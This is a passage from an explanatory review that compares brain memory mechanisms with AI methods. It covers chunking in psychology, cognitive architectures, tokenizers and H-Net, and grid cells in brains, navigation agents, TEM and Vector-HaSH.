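On the four tests, replay does better than sparse codes or binding. Brains replay experience, although it is uncertain how far this protects old memories. Machines that use replay work, it accounted for a large gain in the Atari ablation, and mixing in old data still works in models with billions of weights. However, the machine version that has passed all the tests is very simple. It keeps some old examples and trains on them again. Versions that copy more of the brain have done less well. EWC usually fails when the network has to identify the task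 itself, generative replay still works poorly on photographs, and Titans and Hope have not yet shown a lasting advantage at the scale of leading models. *Position* (2026), which argues for modular memory in AI agents, points out that the hippocampus replays connected sequences in compressed form, whereas most machine replay draws separate examples. Whether that difference matters for learning is still largely untested.

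## Chunking: learning groups of elements as single units

A chunk is a group of elements that someone has learned as a single unit, such as a familiar word or a common arrangement of chess pieces. Chunking affects how much knowledge a person can keep in mind at once. The idea comes from experiments on people rather than recordings of neurons, and programmers have built models of it since the late 1950s.

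### Memory span and chess positions

The psychologist George Miller introduced the term in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). He concluded that short-term memory is limited by the number of chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. After hearing a random list once, people can repeat about seven decimal digits, nine binary digits, or five words drawn from a set of 1,000. The seven decimal digits contain about 23 bits of information, at 3.3 bits each. If 23 bits were the limit, people would remember 23 binary digits, at one bit each, but only two or three words, at about ten bits each.

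If so, people should be able to remember more by building larger chunks. Sidney Smith tested this on himself by learning to rename every three binary digits as one digit from 0 to 7, so that 101000100111001110 became 504716. He could remember 12 of the new digits, which gave him 36 binary digits. With groups of four or five, he could remember about 40 binary digits. Volunteers who studied such a scheme for only five or ten minutes improved less than expected from the number of new digits they could remember, probably because they were still translating one group when the next arrived.

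Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, looked for chunks in a skill that takes years to learn. They showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each. In positions from real games, with 24–26 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed randomly, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from familiarity with chess rather than a better general memory.

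This became a textbook result, although it rested on three players. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments with random positions. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's own. Players recalled only about one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five on real positions. (A player who is 400 points ahead should score about 91% against the weaker player.) *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found that experts did better in 49 of 55 experiments across chess, music, programming and sport. The correlation between expertise and memory for random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for missing studies with weak results.

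The correction helps the theory, because someone who knows thousands of small patterns will find a few of them on a scrambled board by chance. If masters remembered positions only through high-level descriptions, such as the name of an opening, they should have no advantage on scrambled boards. However, masters may also know the geometry of the board better, which would help with any position.

Chunking therefore does well on the first test as a description of human memory, but its mechanism in the brain is less clear. Ann Graybiel's group found neurons in the rat striatum, part of the basal ganglia, that fire mainly at the start and end of a practised routine. This firing could mark the boundaries of a chunk, but the recordings don't show how the brain forms one.

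### EPAM and CHREST: a growing tree of patterns

Herbert Simon and Edward Feigenbaum wrote EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer) to simulate how people memorize nonsense syllables. It stores what it learns in a discrimination network, a tree whose branches test for particular features. Each node of the tree can hold an image, which is a partial record of a pattern. EPAM learns as follows:

1. It starts at the top of the tree and follows the branches that fit the new pattern until none of them do.
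2. It compares the pattern with the image at the node it has reached.
3. If the image is correct but incomplete, it adds a detail.
4. If the image conflicts with the pattern, it adds a branch that tests for the difference.

For example, suppose the program knows DAX and encounters DUK. The first letter leads to the node for DAX, where the second letter conflicts with the image. The program adds a branch for syllables with U in second place and begins a new image there. Learning DUK therefore doesn't overwrite DAX, which could happen in a neural network. EPAM can still forget, because a cue that used to lead to the right node may lead to the wrong one after the tree has grown.

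CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures) applies this method to chess, among other things. Its branches test for pieces on particular squares. Its short-term memory holds pointers to a few nodes, and each pointer can stand for a whole group of pieces. Frequent patterns become templates, which have a fixed core and slots for the pieces that vary. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes a continuing debate about whether templates explain chess experts' memory.

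Gobet and Simon's simulations reproduced the small advantage on random boards, and the program's recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks it had learned. The models therefore pass the second test as theories of memory. But remembering a position is much easier for a machine than playing it well, and the strongest chess programs combine search with neural networks instead of using stored chunks.

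### Soar: turning a solved problem into a rule

In Soar, a cognitive architecture, "chunking" means a method of learning skills. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a cognitive architecture as a fixed set of building blocks for agents with human-like abilities. A Soar agent stores its skills as if-then rules, and all the rules that match the current situation fire in parallel. If they don't determine what to do next, the agent reaches an impasse and opens a substate, a separate workspace in which it tries to solve the problem.

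In *Chunking in Soar* (1986), John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell described how the agent turns the solution into a new rule. Suppose a kitchen robot has to put away a red carton of milk and has no rule that tells it where:

1. The robot opens a substate and reasons that milk spoils unless it is cold, and that things which must stay cold belong in the fridge.
2. It returns a result to the original problem, which is to put the carton in the fridge.
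3. Soar traces back from the result to the facts about the original situation that the reasoning used. The reasoning used the fact that the carton contained milk, but not that it was red.
4. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and a variable replaces the particular carton. The rule is "if the task is to put away a container, and it contains milk, choose the fridge".

The next time, the new rule fires and there is no impasse. Soar can learn a rule from a single case, whereas a neural network usually needs many. This is too fast for a model of human learning. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) reports that researchers modeling human skill learning had to change Soar so that it used a rule only after learning it several times.

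Chunking in this sense mostly makes an agent faster, since the new rule follows from what the agent already knew. To learn something new, the agent needs information from outside. In *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), a human instructor provided that information by teaching a Soar agent new words. Chunking then produced the rules for carrying out new verbs.

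### When learning slows the system down

Each new rule also has a cost, because the agent has to check whether its conditions match. If an agent learns many rules that it seldom uses, the checking can take longer than the reasoning it saves. This is the utility problem, which Steven Minton analysed in the 1980s in a different problem-solving system. The average time that a rule saves per decision is

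$$U = f s - m$$

where $f$ is the share of decisions in which the rule fires, $s$ is the time it saves when it does, and $m$ is the average time spent checking it. For example, a rule might save 100 milliseconds once in every 1,000 decisions, or 0.1 milliseconds per decision on average. If checking it takes 0.2 milliseconds each time, the agent would be faster without it. Minton's remedy was to estimate this value and delete the rules that cost more than they saved.

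Matching even a single rule can also take a lot of computation. Suppose a rule matches routes on a grid where every point has four neighbours. From a given starting point, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, ways to match five steps, and more than a million ways to match ten. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom proposed restricting how agents describe the world, so that each relation has only one possible value. For example, a point has only one neighbour to the north, so matching ten northward steps takes only ten checks. However, the agent then needs more rules because each one covers fewer situations.

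Other remedies make the checking itself more efficient. In 1993, Robert Doorenbos studied several systems that learned large numbers of rules, including one with 113,938. The standard matching methods slowed down as the number of rules grew, partly because each change in an agent's knowledge of the situation affected more rules. Sharing tests among rules with the same conditions helped. When Doorenbos also skipped unnecessary tests, two of the systems learned over 100,000 rules without slowing down much.

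So the utility problem is not a fundamental obstacle to chunking, although good matching methods don't guarantee that the rules are useful or correct. According to the Soar manual, chunking is off by default, and a newer version fixes problems with the generality and correctness of earlier learned rules. An ordinary neural network doesn't have the utility problem, because the computation it needs for each input depends on its size and not on how much it has learned, but it has a corresponding weakness, catastrophic forgetting.

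### Merging what occurs together

EPAM and Soar both build chunks from individual cases. A statistical learner instead looks for elements that follow each other more often than chance would predict. Wu (2025), in *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences*, a doctoral thesis, brings together several models of this kind. They include the hierarchical chunking model (HCM) of 2022, which starts with single symbols and repeats these steps:

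1. It divides the sequence into known chunks, always choosing the longest one that fits.
2. It counts how often each chunk occurs and how often each one follows another.
3. It tests whether neighbouring chunks are statistically independent.
4. It merges a pair that fails the test into a new chunk, then reads the sequence again.

The sequence ABCDDABCDABCABCDDDABCD has 22 symbols and 21 neighbouring pairs. A and B each occur five times. If the order were random, A would come directly before B about 1.2 times (5 × 5 / 21), but it does so five times. For each of the four cases (A or another symbol, followed by B or another symbol), the chi-squared test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides it by the expected count. It then adds up the four results. A total above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

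The table shows what happens if the model merges only the strongest pair each time. B followed by C scores the same as A followed by B, so choosing A and B as the first pair is arbitrary.

| Reading | Pair | Observed | Expected | Chi-squared | Merged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then B | 5 | 1.2 | 21.0 | Yes |
| 1 | C, then D | 4 | 1.7 | 6.4 | Not yet |
| 2 | AB, then C | 5 | 1.6 | 16.0 | Yes |
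| 3 | ABC, then D | 4 | 3.2 | 1.1 | No |

At first, C and D also seem to belong together. But once the model treats ABC as a unit, D follows ABC hardly more often than chance, so the model stops. The sequence now takes 12 units to describe instead of 22. The test isn't reliable with so few symbols, but the procedure is the same for long sequences. Unlike binding, which uses arithmetic to combine any two hypervectors, chunking creates a compound only when the data support it.

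Chunks of fixed symbols can't capture a pattern in which one part varies. Wu, Dayan and colleagues added variables to handle such patterns in *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* (2024). If different chunks occur between the same neighbours, their hierarchical variable model (HVM) groups them into a category and can use the category as part of a larger chunk. HCM also had a version of the utility problem, because it had to search through more chunks as its dictionary grew. HVM stores chunks in a tree, where those that begin the same way share a branch, so the length of the search depends on the tree's depth instead of the number of chunks.

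Wu and colleagues compared HVM with 112 participants who memorized sequences of 12 colours. One group always saw the same sequence, while the other saw sequences in which three positions varied among three colours. Both then learned new sequences that shared only the variable positions with the earlier ones. The group that had practised with variable positions recalled the new sequences faster. Participants tended to take longer to recall sequences that were less likely under HVM, with a correlation of 0.86 during practice and 0.70 on the new sequences.

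Several older LLMs, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, showed no such benefit from practice with variables. But HCM, which has no variables, did show it, so the experiment is weak evidence that variables are what the LLMs lack. Wu's thesis also criticizes LLMs for struggling with mathematical problems outside their training data, which is much less true now that they have solved open problems in mathematics.

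Wu and colleagues tested HVM on 1,000-character samples of ordinary text and compared it with LZ78, a compression algorithm from 1978. HVM needed far fewer dictionary entries, at most about 120 compared with 340 or more. It also described speech to children in slightly fewer units, 36% of the original number compared with 38%. LZ78 used fewer units on the three other kinds of text, for example 41% compared with HVM's 63% on film subtitles. HVM shortened all four kinds of text more than HCM did, so the variables helped with compression. These results pass the second test but provide little evidence on the third, because beating an old compression program on short samples is much easier than beating a well-tuned neural network at prediction.

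### Chunks in language models

Most LLMs already use a form of chunking before training starts. A tokenizer divides text into tokens, usually by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large collection of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In the sequence above, it would also form AB and then ABC. But it would then merge ABC with D, because that is now the most frequent pair, even though D follows ABC about as often as chance predicts.

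BPE resembles the statistical chunking studied in psychology, but it originated in data compression, where Philip Gage published it in 1994. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch adapted it in 2015 so that translation systems could handle rare words. Psychology and data compression probably reached similar methods because giving a short name to a common sequence saves space in any memory.

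Fixed tokens have drawbacks. The model doesn't see the letters inside a token directly, which makes spelling harder, and tokens that suit English may suit Chinese or DNA badly. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, built a network called H-Net that reads bytes and learns where to divide them. It works in four stages:

1. A small encoder network turns each byte into a vector that reflects its context.
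2. A router compares neighbouring vectors and decides where a new chunk begins.
3. The main network, which has most of the weights, processes one vector for each chunk.
4. A decoder network spreads the result back over the bytes and predicts the next one.

The router's score for a boundary before byte $t$ is

$$p_t=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{q_t\cdot k_{t-1}}{\|q_t\|\,\|k_{t-1}\|}\right)$$

where $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are learned transformations of the vectors for that byte and the one before it. The fraction measures how closely the two point in the same direction. If they match exactly, the score is 0, and if they are opposite, it is 1. A new chunk begins when the score is at least 0.5.

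This decision is difficult to train by backpropagation, because a small change in the weights usually moves no boundaries and so doesn't show which direction is better. H-Net therefore blends the outputs of neighbouring chunks when the router is unsure about the boundary between them, so that the error changes gradually with the router's confidence. Another term in the training objective pushes the network towards a chosen average chunk length, so people still decide roughly how much to compress. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) proposes making this target adaptive.

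With the same data and computation, H-Net did slightly better than a strong transformer that used BPE tokens. Its chunks averaged 4.5–5 bytes, about the same as BPE tokens. The main network can itself be an H-Net, which groups the first chunks into larger ones. This two-level version overtook the transformer after 30 billion bytes of training and matched one twice its size on language tests. The improvement was larger where BPE works less well. On a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to, H-Net scored 66.3, compared with 59.9 for the transformer. On DNA, H-Net learned as much as a network without chunking from less than a third of the data.

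These results are better on the third test than any from the psychological models, since the comparison matched computation as well as data. But H-Net's encoder and decoder also use Mamba-2 layers, which summarize a sequence in a running state instead of using attention. In Hwang and colleagues' ablations, replacing these with transformer layers made the results significantly worse, so some of H-Net's advantage over the ordinary transformer may come from the Mamba-2 layers rather than the chunks.

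H-Net has not yet passed the fourth test. The published comparisons include models with somewhat more than a billion weights, far fewer than the leading LLMs have. BPE does work at the scale of the leading LLMs, but its success shows the value of shorter sequences more than the value of learning chunks as people do.

Hwang and colleagues say cognitive psychology inspired their terminology, but H-Net's architecture comes from earlier networks that process bytes at several levels and from U-Net, a design for dividing images into regions. H-Net also has no long-term store of familiar patterns, the feature that matters most in the chess experiments. It computes the boundaries anew for each text, and any information it has about common sequences is spread across weights learned by backpropagation.

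## Grid cells and maps of space

An animal has to keep track of where things are so that it can return to food or find a new way home. Most research on how brains do this concerns place cells in the hippocampus and grid cells in the entorhinal cortex. A place cell typically fires only when the animal is in one particular area of a room. A grid cell fires at many spots, each with six nearest neighbours at equal distances. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described place cells in 1971, and May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group described grid cells in 2005. O'Keefe and the Mosers shared a Nobel Prize for this work.

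### A code made of repeating patterns

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review twenty years of theory about these cells. They list four facts that a theory has to explain:

- The lattice is hexagonal.
- Grid cells belong to groups called modules. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation, but each cell's lattice is shifted relative to the others, so that together they cover the whole floor.
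- An animal has only a handful of modules, and each has its own spacing. Early measurements suggested that each spacing is about 1.4–1.7 times the next smaller one.
- Some cells, called conjunctive cells, have a grid pattern but fire only when the animal also faces a particular direction.

A corridor with 60 positions shows why such a code is useful. With one place cell for each position, an animal would need 60 cells. Suppose it has three modules instead, with 3, 4 and 5 cells. In the module of three, cell 0 fires at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, cell 1 at positions 1, 4, 7 and so on, and cell 2 at the rest. The other modules repeat every 4 and every 5 positions. At position 17, the active cells are 2, 1 and 2, which are the remainders when 17 is divided by 3, 4 and 5. The combination repeats only after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 positions, so 12 cells are enough to distinguish all 60. A fourth module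 with 7 cells would raise the number of positions to 420.

The code is also easy to update as the animal moves. A step to the right moves every module on by one cell, with the first cell following the last, so (2, 1, 2) becomes (0, 2, 3), the code for position 18. The same rule works at every position, and each module can follow it without information from the others. Cells that fired at random sets of places could mark even more positions, but the animal would have to learn separately, for each combination, which one comes next.

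Subtracting one position's code from another's gives the code for the distance between them. Position 42 has the code (0, 2, 2). Subtracting the code for 17, module by module, gives (1, 1, 0), which is the code for 25, the number of steps from 17 to 42. An animal could therefore head straight for a remembered goal across ground it has never visited. *Using Grid Cells for Navigation* (Bush, Barry and colleagues, 2015) calls this vector navigation and describes several neural circuits that could do the calculation, even for distances much longer than the largest grid spacing.

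The disadvantage is that small errors can have large effects. If the module of three slips forward by one cell at position 17, the code becomes (0, 1, 2), which stands for position 57. Path integration, which tracks position by adding up one's own movements, also accumulates errors. A grid code therefore needs regular correction, for example from landmarks.

### Evidence from brains

Dorrell and Whittington consider it well established that grid cells serve path integration, partly because their wiring seems suited to it. The leading model is the continuous attractor network, which is easiest to understand in the fruit fly. A bump of activity on a ring of neurons marks the direction the fly is facing. Other neurons respond when the fly turns and push the bump around the ring. Theorists proposed this circuit in the 1990s, and experimenters later found it in the fly.

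In the version for grid cells, each ordinary grid cell excites conjunctive cells that have the same lattice but respond only to movement in one direction. Each conjunctive cell then excites the ordinary grid cell whose lattice is shifted in that direction. In the corridor, cell 2 of a module would excite a conjunctive cell, "cell 2, moving right", which would excite cell 3. Researchers have estimated the connections between real cells from the timing of their pulses, and the estimates match this shifted pattern.

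In one experiment, researchers removed a type of glutamate receptor from part of the mouse brain that includes the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. People with a genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease show weaker grid signals long before other symptoms appear, which fits the navigation problems many patients have.

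So grid cells do well on the first test, at least for path integration on flat ground. But the lattice bends along the walls of a trapezoidal room and shifts towards rewards, so it is not always a regular measure of distance. In animals that move in three dimensions, the firing spots appear to be scattered instead of forming a lattice.

### Networks that develop grid-like units

In 2018, two groups reported that artificial networks could develop grid-like units when trained to integrate paths. Both used recurrent networks, in which the activity at one moment influences the activity at the next. In the simplest form,

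$$g_{t+1}=\sigma(Wg_t+Va_t+b)$$

where $g_t$ is the activity of the hidden units, $a_t$ is the movement, $W$ and $V$ are weights, $b$ is a constant for each unit and $\sigma$ is a fixed function. Backpropagation adjusts the weights until the network's output gives the right position.

Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained such networks to report their x and y coordinates. According to Dorrell and Whittington, some hidden units fired in grids and others in bands, but the grids were often square instead of hexagonal.

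In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) got closer to the brain's pattern. Their network received the speed and turning of a simulated rat in a square box 2.2 metres wide, and learned to predict the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal the rat's direction. After 15 seconds of movement, its estimate of position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Of the 512 units in the layer just before the output, 129 had significantly hexagonal activity patterns. The spacings of these patterns clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the one before, as in rodents. The team retrained the network 100 times and found grid-like units every time.

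However, the grid-like units appeared only when the team trained the network with some form of regularization, such as dropout, which switches off units at random during training.

### An agent that takes shortcuts

Banino and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, then built the network into an agent that had to find a goal in a virtual maze. Each time the agent reached the goal, it got 10 points, and the program moved it to a random place from which it had to find its way back. A second recurrent network, trained by reinforcement learning, chose the actions. It received the current activity of the layer with grid-like units and a stored copy of that layer's activity from the last visit to the goal. The stored copy guided the agent. When the team replaced it with the layer's activity for a random place, the agent went straight there and circled around.

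The place-cell agent in the table received its true position as simulated place cells. The standard agent had no spatial code and learned from images and rewards. Banino and colleagues also tested a professional video-game player in two of the mazes. Scores are averages per episode. Episodes lasted 210 seconds in the larger maze and 90 seconds in the others.

| Maze | Grid-cell agent | Place-cell agent | Standard agent | Professional player |
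|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 289 | 238 | 112 | – |
| Several rooms | 347 | 259 | 137 | 261 |
| Rooms with doors that change | 284 | 91 | 49 | 241 |
| Larger maze with doors, no retraining | 367 | 176 | 219 | – |
| Maze that tests for shortcuts | 124 | 61 | 60 | – |

In the shortcut maze, only the door furthest from the direct route was open until the agent had reached the goal once. Then all five doors opened, and the grid-cell agent usually took one of the most direct routes. In another maze, the shortest corridor was closed at both ends throughout training. When it opened, the grid-cell agent went through it, while the place-cell agent kept taking the longer route it had learned.

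This passes the second test. The comparison with the professional player is weaker evidence, because the player practised for 15 minutes while the agent trained for a billion steps, or more than six months of continuous play.

The third test requires evidence that the grid pattern caused the gain. One comparison agent contained the same path-integrating network, but passed on its final output, the predicted place cells, instead of the layer with grid-like units. It did substantially worse, so the code in that layer is more useful for navigation than a place code. But this comparison doesn't isolate the grid-like units, which made up only about a fifth of the layer. To test their contribution, the team silenced a quarter of the units in the agent's stored goal code. The agent averaged 126 points when the silenced units were the most grid-like ones and 153 when they were chosen at random.

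DeepMind announced that grid-like representations were "critical for vector-based navigation", which is a strong claim to base on a 17% difference. Banino and colleagues think the difference was small because they trained this agent with parts of the goal code missing, so it learned to cope with damage. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test the most informative alternative, an agent with an equally accurate path-integrating network that had no grid-like units.

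### Do these networks explain grid cells?

In 2019, Ben Sorscher and colleagues argued that the activity patterns of units in the DeepMind network were no more hexagonal than smoothed random noise. They got much clearer lattices by requiring activities to be non-negative and by having the network predict place cells with an unusual response pattern, a central hump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition.

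*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested how much such choices mattered by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration with different architectures, training methods and forms of output. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 cm. Few had even one unit that passed a threshold for being grid-like, although the search concentrated on settings that had produced grids before. Grids did not develop in networks trained to output coordinates or to predict simple bell-shaped place cells. They developed only in networks trained to predict place cells with the inhibitory ring, and only for a narrow range of shapes.

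The reason can be shown with a one-dimensional version of the target, a narrow bell curve minus a wide one:

$$f(x)=\alpha_E\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma_E^2}-\alpha_I\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

Any such shape is a sum of waves, and the strength of the wave with frequency $k$ is proportional to

$$\tilde f(k)=\alpha_E\sigma_E\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-\alpha_I\sigma_I\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

A simple bell curve has only the first term, which is largest at $k=0$, meaning no repetition. Subtracting the wide curve mainly removes the longest waves, so an intermediate wavelength becomes the strongest. This wavelength is about 65 cm when the curves have widths of 10 and 20 cm and the wide curve is half as high as the narrow one. Training favours the strongest waves. When activities can't be negative, it favours a combination of three waves at 60 degrees to each other, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

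The grid spacing therefore came from the target the programmers had chosen. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this by varying the target's width, which changed the spacing. Almost every network had only one module, whereas animals have several. When the simulated place cells had several firing areas of different sizes, as many real ones do, the networks estimated position just as well but the grids disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that researchers would probably never have predicted grid cells from such networks without already knowing about them.

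Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already explained when grids should and should not appear, and Schaeffer and colleagues answered twice more. Dorrell and Whittington respond to the objection about sensitive settings by pointing out that the brain could use the right ones. They take the objection about the shape of the place cells more seriously, because nobody has observed the inhibitory ring in real place cells.

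Their review finds more agreement than this exchange suggests. In their account, grid cells are the best solution to three requirements together: path integration, a precise code for position, and biological limits such as low firing rates that can't be negative. How a model measures precision also matters. Many models reward any increase in the difference between the codes for two positions, even if the codes are already easy to tell apart. Dorrell and colleagues proposed an objective that instead penalizes confusion between positions $x$ and $x'$ according to

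$$e^{-\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $g(x)$ is the code for position $x$. This is 1 if the two codes are identical, but only about 0.01 if they are $3\sigma$ apart, so there is almost nothing to gain from separating them further. The code improves only by distinguishing positions that are still easy to confuse, which favours combinations of several modules. Dorrell and Whittington call this a nonlinear objective. They computed the best code under each set of requirements when neurons are scarce:

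| | Linear objective | Nonlinear objective |
|---|---|---|
| Without path integration | Place cells | Cells with several irregular firing areas |
| With path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

Grid cells are therefore not the most efficient code for position alone. If one cell in a module responds the same way at two places, so does every other cell in it, which is wasteful unless the animal needs the simple update rule.

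The agreement rests partly on Dorrell and Whittington's own work. They know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, and both use the objective above. But one is by Schaeffer and colleagues, the main critics, who found several modules in a trained network after adding further requirements to path integration. No trained network has yet reproduced the brain's use of conjunctive cells.

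The same experiments give less support to the claim that grid cells improve AI than to the claim that networks explain grid cells. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, thousands of networks integrated paths accurately without grid units. Some networks that do have grid units integrate paths using other units with band-like patterns, and can still do so without the grid units. Dorrell and Whittington also find that, with enough neurons, place cells are the best code under every set of requirements. A computer has even less need for a compact code, because it can store a position as two numbers and update them by addition.

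### Reusing the structure of a map

Grid cells might be more useful to AI if their code also helped with problems other than navigation. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model based on this idea, which keeps the structure of a situation separate from its contents so that it can reuse the structure when the contents change. For example, on any street grid, walking one block north, east, south and then west brings you back to the start, whatever shops are on the corners.

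The model, known as TEM, works in four steps:

1. A structural code, which plays the role of the entorhinal cortex, changes with each action. Each kind of action has its own weights, so "north" always has the same effect on the code.
2. The model combines the structural code with what it observes, such as a particular shop. This combination plays the role of the hippocampus.
3. It stores the combination in an associative memory with a Hebbian rule.
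4. To predict what it will see next, it updates the structural code and uses the result as a cue to the memory.

Backpropagation trains the model on many environments with the same structure but different contents. In a new environment, the model can then predict what lies at the end of a path it has never taken, if it has reached that place before by another route. The structure can also be non-spatial. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* describes the model inferring unseen relations in social hierarchies and drawing conclusions such as A > C from A > B and B > C. Some experiments have also found grid-like signals in people thinking about abstract concepts.

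Some of TEM's units resemble grid cells and place cells. However, Dorrell and Whittington (Whittington led the work on TEM) note that TEM's designers built the modules into the network, so the modules did not emerge by themselves.

TEM also turned out to be closely related to transformers. Whittington and colleagues, in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021), started from the fact that retrieval from a Hebbian memory, like reading from sparse distributed memory, is nearly the same operation as attention. In their modified transformer, the queries and keys contain only the structural codes $e$, and the values contain only the observations $x$. The prediction is

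$$\hat x_t=\frac{\sum_{i<t} e^{\beta\,e_t\cdot e_i}\,x_i}{\sum_{i<t} e^{\beta\,e_t\cdot e_i}},\qquad e_{t+1}=\sigma(W_{a_t}e_t)$$

where $W_{a_t}$ is the weight matrix for the action taken at time $t$. The model retrieves what it observed at earlier times when the structural code was similar. An ordinary transformer also adds information about position to each token, but this depends only on the token's place in the text. Here the model learns how each action changes the position.

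The modified transformer developed units like grid cells and place cells, and it performed much better than the original TEM. So the practical benefit went mainly from AI to neuroscience. Whittington and colleagues say that the link is a mathematical relation between a transformer and certain models of the hippocampus, and that similar-looking units alone would not show that brains work like transformers. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) goes further, arguing that a transformer does the job of the hippocampal system, one component of a larger architecture. It presents this as an analogy of function, not anatomy. The mathematical relation doesn't settle this broader claim, because it applies to a transformer modified to resemble the hippocampal model.

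### Vector-HaSH: attaching memories to a grid

*Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a memory model called Vector-HaSH. The model treats the positions of a grid-cell code as labels and attaches memories to them, whether or not the memories are about space.

The model addresses a weakness of associative memories such as Hopfield networks. Once a Hopfield network holds too many patterns, it loses even those it could recall before, a failure known as the "memory cliff". The stored patterns determine both what the network remembers and which states are stable, so they interfere with one another.

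Vector-HaSH separates these two jobs. With grid modules of periods 3, 4 and 5 in each of two dimensions, for example, 9 + 16 + 25 = 50 cells give 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations. Fixed random connections turn each combination into a pattern of activity in the hippocampal cells. Connections back to the grid cells, learned once and then fixed, make every combination stable. This circuit is called the scaffold. To store an image, the model picks an unused combination and strengthens the connections between the image and the matching hippocampal pattern, using a Hebb-like rule instead of backpropagation.

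Recall starts with a damaged image, which produces a noisy hippocampal pattern. The scaffold corrects this pattern to the exact stored one, and the learned connections turn it back into an image. Recall is perfect until the number of images exceeds the number of hippocampal cells. After that, the detail recalled from each image falls in inverse proportion to the number stored. With 400 hippocampal cells and 3,600 images, the model would keep about a ninth of the information in each image but still retrieve the right one.

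The ablations support the idea that the grid is important. When Chandra and colleagues replaced the hippocampal patterns with random ones that did not come from the grid cells, the number of stable combinations collapsed. With the grid, the model also had to be trained on only a tiny fraction of the combinations to make all of them stable. This ability nearly disappeared when they replaced the grid states with equally sparse random patterns.

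The advantage is greatest for sequences. A Hopfield-type network must reconstruct the whole next pattern from the current one, and it failed within about 50 steps. Vector-HaSH stores only which way to move on the grid, which takes two numbers. It recalled a sequence of 14,000 positions with 500 hippocampal and 275 grid cells. Images attached to such a sequence lose detail as more are added, but they stay in the right order because errors in one image don't affect the next step.

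Vector-HaSH also learned maps of 11 rooms in turn, without replay. It could still work out its position from the landmarks in every room, although its memory of the landmarks had become less detailed. Each room gets its own region of the grid code, which avoids one kind of catastrophic forgetting. But because Vector-HaSH keeps memories separate, it doesn't extract what they have in common, which TEM is designed to do. McClelland and colleagues saw the same limitation in other codes with little overlap.

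Chandra and colleagues compared the model with several Hopfield networks and with an autoencoder of the same size, a network trained by backpropagation to reproduce its input. Vector-HaSH's recall degraded less than theirs as the number of patterns grew. This partly meets the third test, but an engineer would not choose Hopfield networks or autoencoders to store a large collection. A database keeps each image in its own location and recalls it exactly, and attention can search thousands of stored items by content. Both use more storage as items are added, whereas Vector-HaSH shows how recall from a fixed number of connections can degrade gradually instead of failing. This matters more for a brain than for a computer that can add memory cheaply. In MIT's *How one brain circuit encodes memories both places and events*, Ila Fiete, the senior researcher on both Vector-HaSH and the critique of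 grid-cell networks, called Vector-HaSH a "first-draft model" of the brain's memory circuit.

### Beyond small mazes

Most of these experiments were very small. The largest maze for the DeepMind agent was 2.7 by 4.25 metres, the networks in Schaeffer and colleagues' study moved around a 2.2-metre box, and Vector-HaSH stored images of 3,600 pixels. The main advantage of a compact code is that the number of positions it can represent grows much faster than the number of cells, and experiments at this scale are unlikely to show that advantage.

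The best test at a larger scale dates from 2008, when Michael Milford and Gordon Wyeth used RatSLAM, a mapping system modelled on the rat hippocampus, to map 66 km of suburban roads from a car with a single camera. RatSLAM tracked position with an attractor network and corrected the errors when it recognized a familiar scene. The map was coherent, so the general approach can work outside the laboratory. But Milford and Wyeth designed the network by hand, and the result doesn't show that a grid code was better than ordinary coordinates. Most robots today use ordinary coordinates and correct errors with statistical methods.

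Many large language models use a code with similar arithmetic, called rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. It divides the components of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. Some pairs complete a full turn within a few tokens, others only after thousands. Each pair behaves much like a one-dimensional grid module because it repeats with its own period and turns by the same amount with each step forward. The match between a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on where they are in the text. Su and colleagues designed the encoding to have this property and did not take the idea from grid cells.

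## Concepts as regions in a geometric space

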